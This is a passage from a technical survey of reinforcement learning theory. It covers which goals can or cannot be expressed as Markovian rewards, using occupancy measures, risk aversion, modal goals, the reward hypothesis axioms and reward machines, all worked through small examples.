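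The remedy is to search for rewards R(s, a, d) under which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium. Because d can take infinitely many values, the learner has to assume a family of functions for R. The entropy-regularised expert discussed earlier also had a non-linear goal, since the bonus for random actions is a concave function of occupancy. Its reward was identifiable up to potential shaping because the learner knew the form of that bonus.

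### Combining several returns

Many non-linear goals are defined in terms of the returns J₁, …, Jₖ of several ordinary rewards R₁, …, Rₖ. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking based on these returns only if some weighted sum w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ gives the same ranking.

The proof relies on the shape of the polytope. If a single reward R reproduces the ranking, its return J is a function of J₁, …, Jₖ, so any change in occupancy that leaves these returns the same also leaves J the same. Inside the polytope, small changes are possible in every direction that the flow constraints allow. Because returns are linear, this relationship between J and the other returns extends from small changes to large ones. A linear function that changes only when J₁, …, Jₖ change must be a weighted sum of them, up to a constant. Skalse and Abate compare this with a theorem by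 the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Lexicographic goals, which use a second return only to break ties in the first, fail this test. Suppose staying in B comes first and staying in A breaks ties. Q is then best, and P ranks above T because both have a first return of 0. A reward of 1 for staying in B and 0.01 for staying in A ranks these three corners correctly but misranks a policy with the occupancy measure 0.99 T + 0.01 Q. That policy has a first return of 0.005, so it should rank above P, but the combined reward gives it 0.005 and P 0.01. A smaller bonus for staying in A reduces the number of such errors but never removes them all, and a bonus of zero no longer breaks ties. The theorem holds whenever at least two of the rewards are neither trivial, equivalent nor opposite.

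The errors in this example are small, since an agent maximizing the combined reward never gives up more than 0.01 of the first return to increase the second. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent could lose in general when a designer approximates such a goal with a single reward.

The max-min goal, which ranks policies by their lowest return, also can't be expressed as a single reward unless one return is the lowest for every policy. If one reward is for staying in A and the other is for staying in B, P and Q each have a lowest return of 0, while the mixture (1/3)P + (2/3)Q from the apprenticeship game has a return of 1/3 under both rewards. The max-min goal therefore ranks the mixture above both P and Q, which a weighted sum can't do.

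### When the utility itself may be wrong

The max-min goal is also a way to deal with a misspecified reward. A designer who knows only that one of two rewards is right can choose the policy with the best worst case. In the example, this guarantees 1/3, but the designer gives up the chance of a higher value. P would get 1 if the right reward were the one for staying in A, and Q would get 1/2 if it were the one for staying in B.

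*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* extends this idea from uncertain rewards to uncertain utilities. The designer specifies a set of possible utilities and trains the policy to maximize its worst-case utility over the set. If every utility in the set is linear, this is ordinary reward-robust reinforcement learning. Constrained problems also fit this form, with the unknown multipliers in place of the unknown utility.

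The paper's main new case is exploration with features that change after training. In traffic control, for example, training might use average speed as a substitute for commuting time. The goal is to make the agent's experience vary in every direction of the feature space, which the paper measures by the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix of average feature products. When the features are uncertain, finding the worst case is no longer a concave problem, and simple alternating updates can cycle. The paper therefore adds a penalty that keeps both the policy and the worst-case utility near their recent values. Under further assumptions, it proves that the updates converge to a point where small changes bring no improvement, though this may not be the best policy. The method protects only against errors in the set that the designer chose.

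### One run or the average over many

An occupancy measure averages over runs. This doesn't affect a return, because the average return over runs equals the return of the average occupancy. It does affect an entropy goal, because the average occupancy can be evenly spread even when each run is lopsided.

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, give the example of an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore each once. The best policy without memory chooses a room at random each time the agent is in the middle. This covers the rooms evenly on average over many runs, but in a single run the agent may explore the left room twice, the right room twice or each room once. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli call these outcomes equally likely, but with fair and independent choices the agent would see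 both rooms in only half the runs. An agent that remembers where it has been can see both rooms every time.

The gap can be large, as the two-state example shows. One way to use the mixture of policies from the game above is to draw P, Q or T at the start of each run with the optimal weights. The average occupancy then has the maximum entropy of 1.284, but the average entropy of a single run is 0.48. Another agent moves to B, stays there for one step, moves back and then stays in A for good. Each of its runs has the occupancy measure (1/8, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8), with an entropy of 1.213. This is the highest entropy that a single run can have, since the first step carries half the weight. No stationary policy can achieve this entropy on every run, because the agent has to act differently on its first and second visits to A.

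*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) compares the usual objective, which it calls "infinite trials", with one that applies F to the visits in a limited number of runs. The paper proves that the loss from optimising the wrong objective is at most proportional to 1/√n for n runs, so it matters most when n is small, as with a trading strategy that runs only once in the real world. It also tests the two objectives on tasks with a single run each. In an exploration task with three states and six steps, the policy optimised for one run always visited the states equally often, while the policy optimised for the average sometimes didn't. In an imitation task of 12 steps, only the single-run policy matched the expert's state frequencies every time.

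*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) shows that with discounting, the difference remains even when runs are infinitely long, contrary to the earlier expectation that it would fade. In the paper's example, an agent leaves its starting state for one of two others and stays there for good. The goal is to minimise the sum of squared state occupancies, which is low when visits are even. If the agent chooses at random and γ = 0.9, the average occupancy is (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), which scores 0.415. Every individual run has an occupancy of 0.9 in one of the two final states and scores 0.82. When the goal applies to the average of K runs, the expected gap is 0.405/K, so ten runs reduce it to about 0.04.

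Without discounting, the gap disappears for continuous, bounded goals if every policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, because one long run then has the same frequencies as many runs. If the agent can get stuck in different parts of the environment, as in this example, the gap remains even with infinitely long runs.

Optimising for a single run is much harder than solving a convex MDP. Some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal, but Mutti, De Santi and Restelli prove that finding one for the entropy goal is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. If the state includes the whole history, F becomes an ordinary reward that the agent receives at the end of the run. But the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. With three states and six steps, there can be up to 729 sequences of states.

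## Goals that depend on history or on what could have happened

For many goals, the order and timing of events matter. A nurse, for example, should check for allergies before giving a drug. An occupancy measure doesn't record the order in which states are visited. Other goals, such as always being able to return to the starting point, concern events that may never happen.

### A memoryless twin for every policy

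An agent with a memory can base each action on everything that has happened so far. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that, with discounting, every such policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy. We find the stationary policy's action probabilities as before, by dividing the occupancy of each state-action pair by the occupancy of its state. The flow constraints hold for every policy, with or without a memory, and they have only one solution once the action probabilities in each state are fixed. The two policies must therefore have the same occupancy measure. The theorem also covers infinite sets of states and actions. Without discounting, it needs an extra condition because the occupancy of some states may be infinite.

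Their example has one state and two actions. Looping returns to the same state, and stopping ends the run. Suppose a counting policy loops twice and then stops. With γ = 0.5, its three steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so looping has an occupancy of 3/4 and stopping an occupancy of 1/8. The remaining 1/8 belongs to the time after the run ends. The twin therefore loops with probability (3/4)/(7/8) = 6/7 at every step.

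If the goal is to stop at exactly the third step, the counting policy always succeeds. The twin succeeds only if it loops twice and then stops, which happens with probability (6/7)² · (1/7) = 36/343, or about 0.105. Its runs last seven steps on average instead of three, but discounting gives the late steps very little weight. No stationary policy succeeds with probability greater than 4/27, or about 0.148.

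Both policies have the same return under every Markovian reward, so none can make the counting policy score higher than its twin. Laroche and colleagues note that the twin depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, it would loop with probability 0.70.

The theorem is useful for learning from stored data, which often come from many policies or from one policy that changed as it learned. It implies that a single stationary policy could have produced the same occupancies, so guarantees that assume such a policy extend to these data. Methods that learn from whole runs don't benefit in this way, because the stationary policy may produce a different distribution of runs. The stationary policy is guaranteed only to have some chance of producing any finite stretch of behaviour that the original policy can produce.

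### When occupancy does determine the runs

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) proves a result that seems to contradict this example. In the paper's setting, two policies have the same occupancy measure if and only if they produce the same distribution of runs.

The result covers only stationary policies, so it doesn't apply to the counting policy, which isn't stationary. For a stationary policy, dividing the occupancy of each state-action pair by the total occupancy of its state gives the action probabilities in every state the policy visits. These probabilities, together with the environment, determine how likely every run is. Each point of the polytope is the occupancy measure of one stationary policy, apart from choices in states it never visits, but it may also be that of many policies with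 a memory.

For stationary policies, we can therefore compute the probability of stopping at exactly the third step from the occupancy measure:

d(loop)² · d(stop) / (d(loop) + d(stop))³

This gives 0.105 for the twin, which is correct, but also for the counting policy, whose true probability is 1. A function of occupancy can therefore rank all stationary policies correctly and still be wrong about an agent that remembers what it has done.

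### Seventeen ways to state a goal

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms, or ways of stating a goal. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. The table shows five of the formalisms, and each can express everything that those above it can.

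| Formalism | How it evaluates a policy | A goal it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian reward | Weighted sum of occupancies | Press different buttons in two rooms |
| Reward machine | Discounted rewards that depend on a finite memory | Never enter B, with any risk as bad as certainty |
| Function of trajectories | Average score of whole runs | Go left with probability at least 1/2 |
| Function of occupancy | Any number computed from the occupancy measure | Some goals with strict priorities |
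| Ordering of occupancy measures | Any ranking of occupancy measures | A preference about states that no policy under comparison visits |

The button example adapts a construction by David Abel and colleagues (2021). Two rooms each have a red and a green button, and pressing either button takes the agent to the other room. The agent starts in either room with equal probability, and the goal is to press a different colour in each room. An equal mixture of the two policies that achieve this has an occupancy of 1/4 on every room-button pair, and so does an equal mixture of "always red" and "always green", which both fail. Under any Markovian reward, the two good policies therefore have the same average return as the two bad ones, so both good policies can't rank above both bad ones.

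Scoring whole runs solves this problem, but it can't express every goal. Suppose an agent chooses once between a left and a right door, and the goal is only to go left with probability at least 1/2. Always going left meets this goal and always going right doesn't, so the run through the left door must have the higher score. The average score then rises with the probability of going left, so always going left scores higher than a fair coin toss, although both satisfy the goal equally well. A function of occupancy can include the threshold directly. The chance constraints discussed under safety have the same form.

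Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes runs with words such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Each statement is either true or false of a run, and the value of a policy is the probability that the statement is true of a run the policy produces. LTL is therefore a special case of scoring whole runs.

In the two-state example, "never enter B" has a value of 1 for an agent that always stays in A. If the agent leaves A with probability 0.01 at each step, it will eventually enter B, so the value is 0. A discounted return cannot jump like this. With γ = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for staying in A, a leaving probability of 0.01 lowers the return only from 1 to 0.98 if the agent then stays in B. Subramani and colleagues prove that reward machines cannot produce such jumps either.

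But LTL can't express everything that a Markovian reward can. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, each deterministic policy produces a single run, and an LTL statement is either true or false of that run. LTL can therefore sort P, Q and T into two groups but can't rank all three in strict order. The long-run average reward, another of the 17 formalisms, isn't affected by differences that occur only in the first part of a run.

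Some of the equivalences in the comparison have little practical use. For instance, functions of several returns are as expressive as functions of occupancy only if the designer may use one reward for each possible transition. Another proof gives every run a different return and applies an arbitrary function to that return, which requires infinite precision.

Occupancy's high position in the table also depends on the restriction to stationary policies. If policies may use their history, a reward machine can give different returns to two policies with the same occupancy measure, as the counting example will show, so orderings of occupancy measures no longer cover everything reward machines can express. The negative results all still hold, because adding policies cannot make an impossible ranking possible, but Subramani and colleagues leave open parts of the comparison for policies with memory.

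### Why a reward cannot express risk aversion

Many people would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function to each outcome before averaging. With the square root, the certain 5 becomes 2.24, while the gamble averages 1.66.

In reinforcement learning, the outcome is the discounted return of a whole run. The three policies from the discussion of safety constraints, which share the occupancy measure M, show what a risk-averse designer would care about. The reward is 1 for staying in B.

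| Policy | Average return | Average square root of return |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A with probability 2/3, then remain in B | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Toss a coin once, then follow P or Q | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Stay once, then move to B and remain there | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The policy in the last row has the same return in every run, so it is the best choice for anyone who dislikes risk. No function of occupancy, linear or not, can score it above the other two, because all three policies have the same occupancy measure.

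Could the designer change the reward so that its return in every run is the square root of the old one? Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible when γ is at least 0.5. If two Markovian rewards with returns G₁ and G₂ rank all conceivable runs in the same order, then

G₁ = b · G₂ + a

for some constant a and some positive b. The designer can change only the scale and the zero point, and neither affects how the agent weighs a gamble against a certain outcome. The theorem rules out the exponential, isoelastic and quadratic utility functions, which are the usual models of risk aversion.

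The proof assigns an occupancy measure to each individual run. Consider runs that contain only two state-action pairs, x and y, in any order. With γ = 0.5, every number between 0 and 1 is the sum of some selection of the step weights, as in binary notation. So for any share of the total weight, some run gives x that share. The same holds for larger γ and for any other two pairs. Returns are linear in these shares, so two rewards that order all such runs identically can differ only by a scale factor and a constant.

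When γ is below 0.5, x can't have every possible share of the weight. With γ = 0.4, the first step has a weight of 0.6, so no run gives x a share between 0.4 and 0.6. Skalse and Abate leave open whether their theorem needs the limit of 0.5, but it does need some lower limit on γ. Suppose γ = 0.2 and three state-action pairs have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The first step at which two runs differ in reward always decides which has the higher return, because all later steps together have only a quarter of its weight. Lowering the middle reward from 0.5 to 0.4 therefore doesn't change the ranking of any two runs, even though the new return isn't a rescaled version of the old one. In practice γ is usually 0.9 or more, so this exception matters little.

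A more important qualification is that the theorem covers all conceivable runs, including those that the environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, each run ends at its own leaf, so a reward at the leaf can make the return equal any function of the original return. An agent whose state is its growing transcript is in such an environment. But Skalse and Abate point out that constructing this reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward wouldn't transfer to another environment.

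### What the agent could have done

An agent can obey the instruction "always be able to return to the start" without ever going back. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal, a term from philosophy for facts about what is possible or necessary.

The two-state example shows why these goals are difficult to express. An agent that follows Q moves to B and stays there. It obeys the instruction because it could return to A at any time. If the fault described earlier occurs, "move" in B leaves the agent in B. Q still produces the same run and the same occupancy measure, but the agent now breaks the instruction as soon as it enters B, because an action it never takes would no longer return it to A.

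A modal reward therefore takes the transition probabilities as an additional input. For a known environment, it reduces to an ordinary list of rewards. If the penalty for being unable to return is 1, the list is all zeros before the fault and has −1 for both actions in B afterward. Skalse and Abate prove that for any particular environment, some ordinary reward gives the right ranking. They also prove that no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward doesn't depend on the transitions in any way that matters. To write the list by hand, the designer would have to find every state from which return is impossible. Skalse and Abate argue that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in environments that nobody has mapped.

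Modal goals can also make behaviour more robust. A robot trained in simulation to avoid only the unsafe states themselves may pass very close to them, so a small error in the simulation could cause an accident. If the robot instead avoids any state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one, it keeps a safety margin. Research on avoiding side effects, including work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, has a similar aim, which Skalse and Abate consider natural to express in modal terms.

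They also sketch a learning method but have not tested it. For each ability that matters, the agent learns how well it could perform a separate task. For the ability to return, the task gives a reward of 1 for entering the starting state and has a discount factor close to 1. The best value achievable from a state s, V(s), is 0 if return is impossible. The designer then multiplies the main reward for reaching a state s′ by tanh V(s′), which is 0 when V(s′) is 0 and close to 1 when V(s′) is large. After the fault, the agent would earn nothing for being in B.

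The agent can learn all these values at once with a method such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another. Skalse and Abate expect this to converge in small environments. They warn, however, that the agent may neglect places that are unimportant for the main task and so learn too little about what it could do there. The designer must also list the relevant abilities and could forget one.

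### When a Markovian reward is enough

Another line of research starts from the opposite side and asks which goals a Markovian reward can express. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where each lottery gives probabilities to finite histories. They begin with the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

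- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion doesn't change which of the two is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

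These axioms hold if and only if each history h has a utility u(h) and the preferences rank lotteries by expected utility. This already gives a reward for each step, namely the change in utility, but that reward may depend on the entire history. A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. In terms of utility, it requires that placing the same transition t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

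u(t·h) − u(t·h′) = γ(t) · (u(h) − u(h′))

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markovian reward r such that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h). The discount may vary between transitions, unlike the fixed γ of a standard MDP. This hardly affects the polytope as long as the discounts stay below 1. Each inflow in the flow constraints is multiplied by its own discount, so the constraints remain linear, although the entries of an occupancy measure no longer have to sum to 1.

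The goal of stopping at exactly the third step violates the fifth axiom. The histories "loop, stop" and "stop" both fail, so the difference between them is 0. Adding a loop to the front of each gives "loop, loop, stop", which succeeds, and "loop, stop", which fails. The difference is now 1, but multiplying 0 by any factor γ(t) still gives 0. Maximising the average square root of return also satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth.

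The goal of going left with probability at least 1/2 violates independence. Always going left and tossing a fair coin both meet this goal, so they are equally good. If we mix each half and half with always going right, the probabilities of going left fall to 1/2 and 1/4, so only the first mixture meets the goal. A modal goal, which depends on what could have happened, falls outside this framework because the same history can be acceptable in one environment and unacceptable in another.

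Silviu Pitis (2019) considered preferences over state-policy pairs and argued that a fixed discount factor can't represent every rational preference. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) showed that memoryless preferences can be represented by a reward for each transition and a factor that multiplies the future return. An ordinary sum of rewards requires a stronger condition.

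Abel and colleagues (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and for each definition they give a task that no Markovian reward can express. Skalse and Abate give a simple example for sets of acceptable policies, "always go in the same direction". If always going north and always going south are both optimal under some reward, then any policy that goes north in some states and south in others is also optimal.

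The two sets of results are consistent, because a goal that no Markovian reward can express must break an axiom or lie outside the framework. Researchers disagree about which goals a designer can reasonably have. Bowling and colleagues, who include Abel, object that defining goals by behaviour can have odd consequences. In one of the earlier examples, the agent would have to experience outcomes that cannot occur to achieve its goal. Subramani and colleagues ask whether their own counterexamples reveal a weakness of rewards or are just unreasonable goals. They suggest that if preferences ought to satisfy independence and continuity, there may be little to gain from going beyond scores for whole runs.

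*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is more critical, and stresses that anyone who writes down a Markovian reward has accepted all five axioms. The axioms exclude goals that involve values a person can't compare or measure on a common scale. For instance, a person may have no settled preference between justice and mercy, which is different from being indifferent between an apple and a banana.

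The fifth axiom seems much easier to reject than the other four. The nurse's goal of checking for allergies before giving a drug violates it, but that goal is not irrational. A goal that violates only this axiom still has a utility for every history, so giving the agent a suitable memory is enough to fix the violation.

### Adding a memory to the state

A reward machine, introduced by Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues in 2018, provides such a memory. It has a finite set U of memory states and a rule that updates the memory after each transition. The reward can depend on both the memory and the transition. In the button example, the machine stores the last colour and gives a reward of 1 whenever the next colour is different. With γ = 0.5, the two policies that use both colours have a return of 1/2, since the first press earns nothing, and the two that use only one colour have a return of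 0.

As in the earlier examples, adding the memory to the state makes the reward Markovian. The enlarged environment has |S||U||A| occupancies and |S||U| flow constraints, so its polytope has dimension |S||U|(|A| − 1), or less if some combinations of environment state and memory state can't occur.

Rewarding a stop at the third step requires a memory that distinguishes no loops, one loop, two loops and more than two, which raises the dimension from 1 to 4. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for stopping after exactly two loops, which makes the return 1/8 of the probability of success. The counting policy has a return of 0.125, and its former twin has a return of 0.013. The counting policy is stationary and deterministic in the enlarged environment, so it is now a corner of the polytope, and an ordinary linear program can find it.

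How much the polytope grows depends on what the agent has to remember. The table gives approximate upper limits for an environment with 20 states and two actions per state.

| What the agent remembers | Memory states | Entries in the occupancy measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 40 |
| Whether it has checked for allergies | 2 | 80 |
| The last state-action pair | 40 | 1,600 |
| Which of ten places it has visited | 1,024 | 40,960 |
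| The last three state-action pairs | 64,000 | 2.6 million |
| Everything in the last ten steps | 10¹⁶ | 4 · 10¹⁷ |

An agent can easily remember one well-chosen fact about the past, but keeping a complete record is infeasible. If the designer can state the goal in temporal logic, standard methods can translate it into an automaton whose states supply the memory. To express risk aversion, the agent would have to remember the reward it has collected so far and how heavily later rewards are discounted. These are numbers rather than a short list of facts, so a finite machine usually has to round them.

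Adding memory doesn't make every goal in this section expressible as a reward. The threshold on the probability of going left applies to all runs together, so it remains a non-linear function of occupancy however much an agent remembers. A modal goal depends on what an agent could have done instead, which a record of the past doesn't show.

### Learning what to remember

Often nobody knows in advance which facts about the past matter. A learner then has to infer which facts to remember as well as the rewards, just as it may have to infer what human raters keep track of when they compare whole runs.

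Too little memory can produce a badly wrong reward. Suppose a learner without memory observes runs of the twin, along with a reward of 1 for each success. Stopping is sometimes rewarded, so the learner estimates an average reward of 0.105 for it. An agent that maximises this estimate stops at the first step, since waiting only discounts the reward, and never succeeds. More data from the same policy would make the estimate more precise but not change this behaviour.

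When the same state-action pair receives different rewards at different times, the state may be missing relevant history, or the rewards may be random. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) allows for both causes at once. Its algorithm infers a reward machine with random rewards from recorded runs and uses it to learn an optimal policy.

A third possible cause is that the agent can't observe the whole state. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers this case, where both transitions and rewards can seem to depend on the past. Its review of earlier work shows that finding a machine can be hard. Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) used local search and found that, under partial observability, the smallest machine isn't necessarily the best. Later methods turned the task into an integer linear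 program or the fitting of a hidden Markov model, and the paper describes both as more computationally demanding than the original problem. Maor Gaon and Ronen Brafman (2020) instead inferred automata using classical methods from the study of formal grammars.

The available data may also fit several machines. Suppose an expert always presses red in the first room and green in the second. The expert may want to use different colours, or may like red in one room and green in the other. The second explanation needs no memory, so a learner that favours small machines would adopt it. If the agent then presses green in the first room by accident, an expert who wants different colours would press red in the second room, while one with a favourite colour for each room would press green.

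Observing the expert for longer wouldn't help, because the expert never makes this mistake. A learner that can choose its own data could request a demonstration that starts just after the mistake. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) studies active learning of this general kind. But the learner must already allow for the possibility that the last colour matters before it would request such a demonstration.
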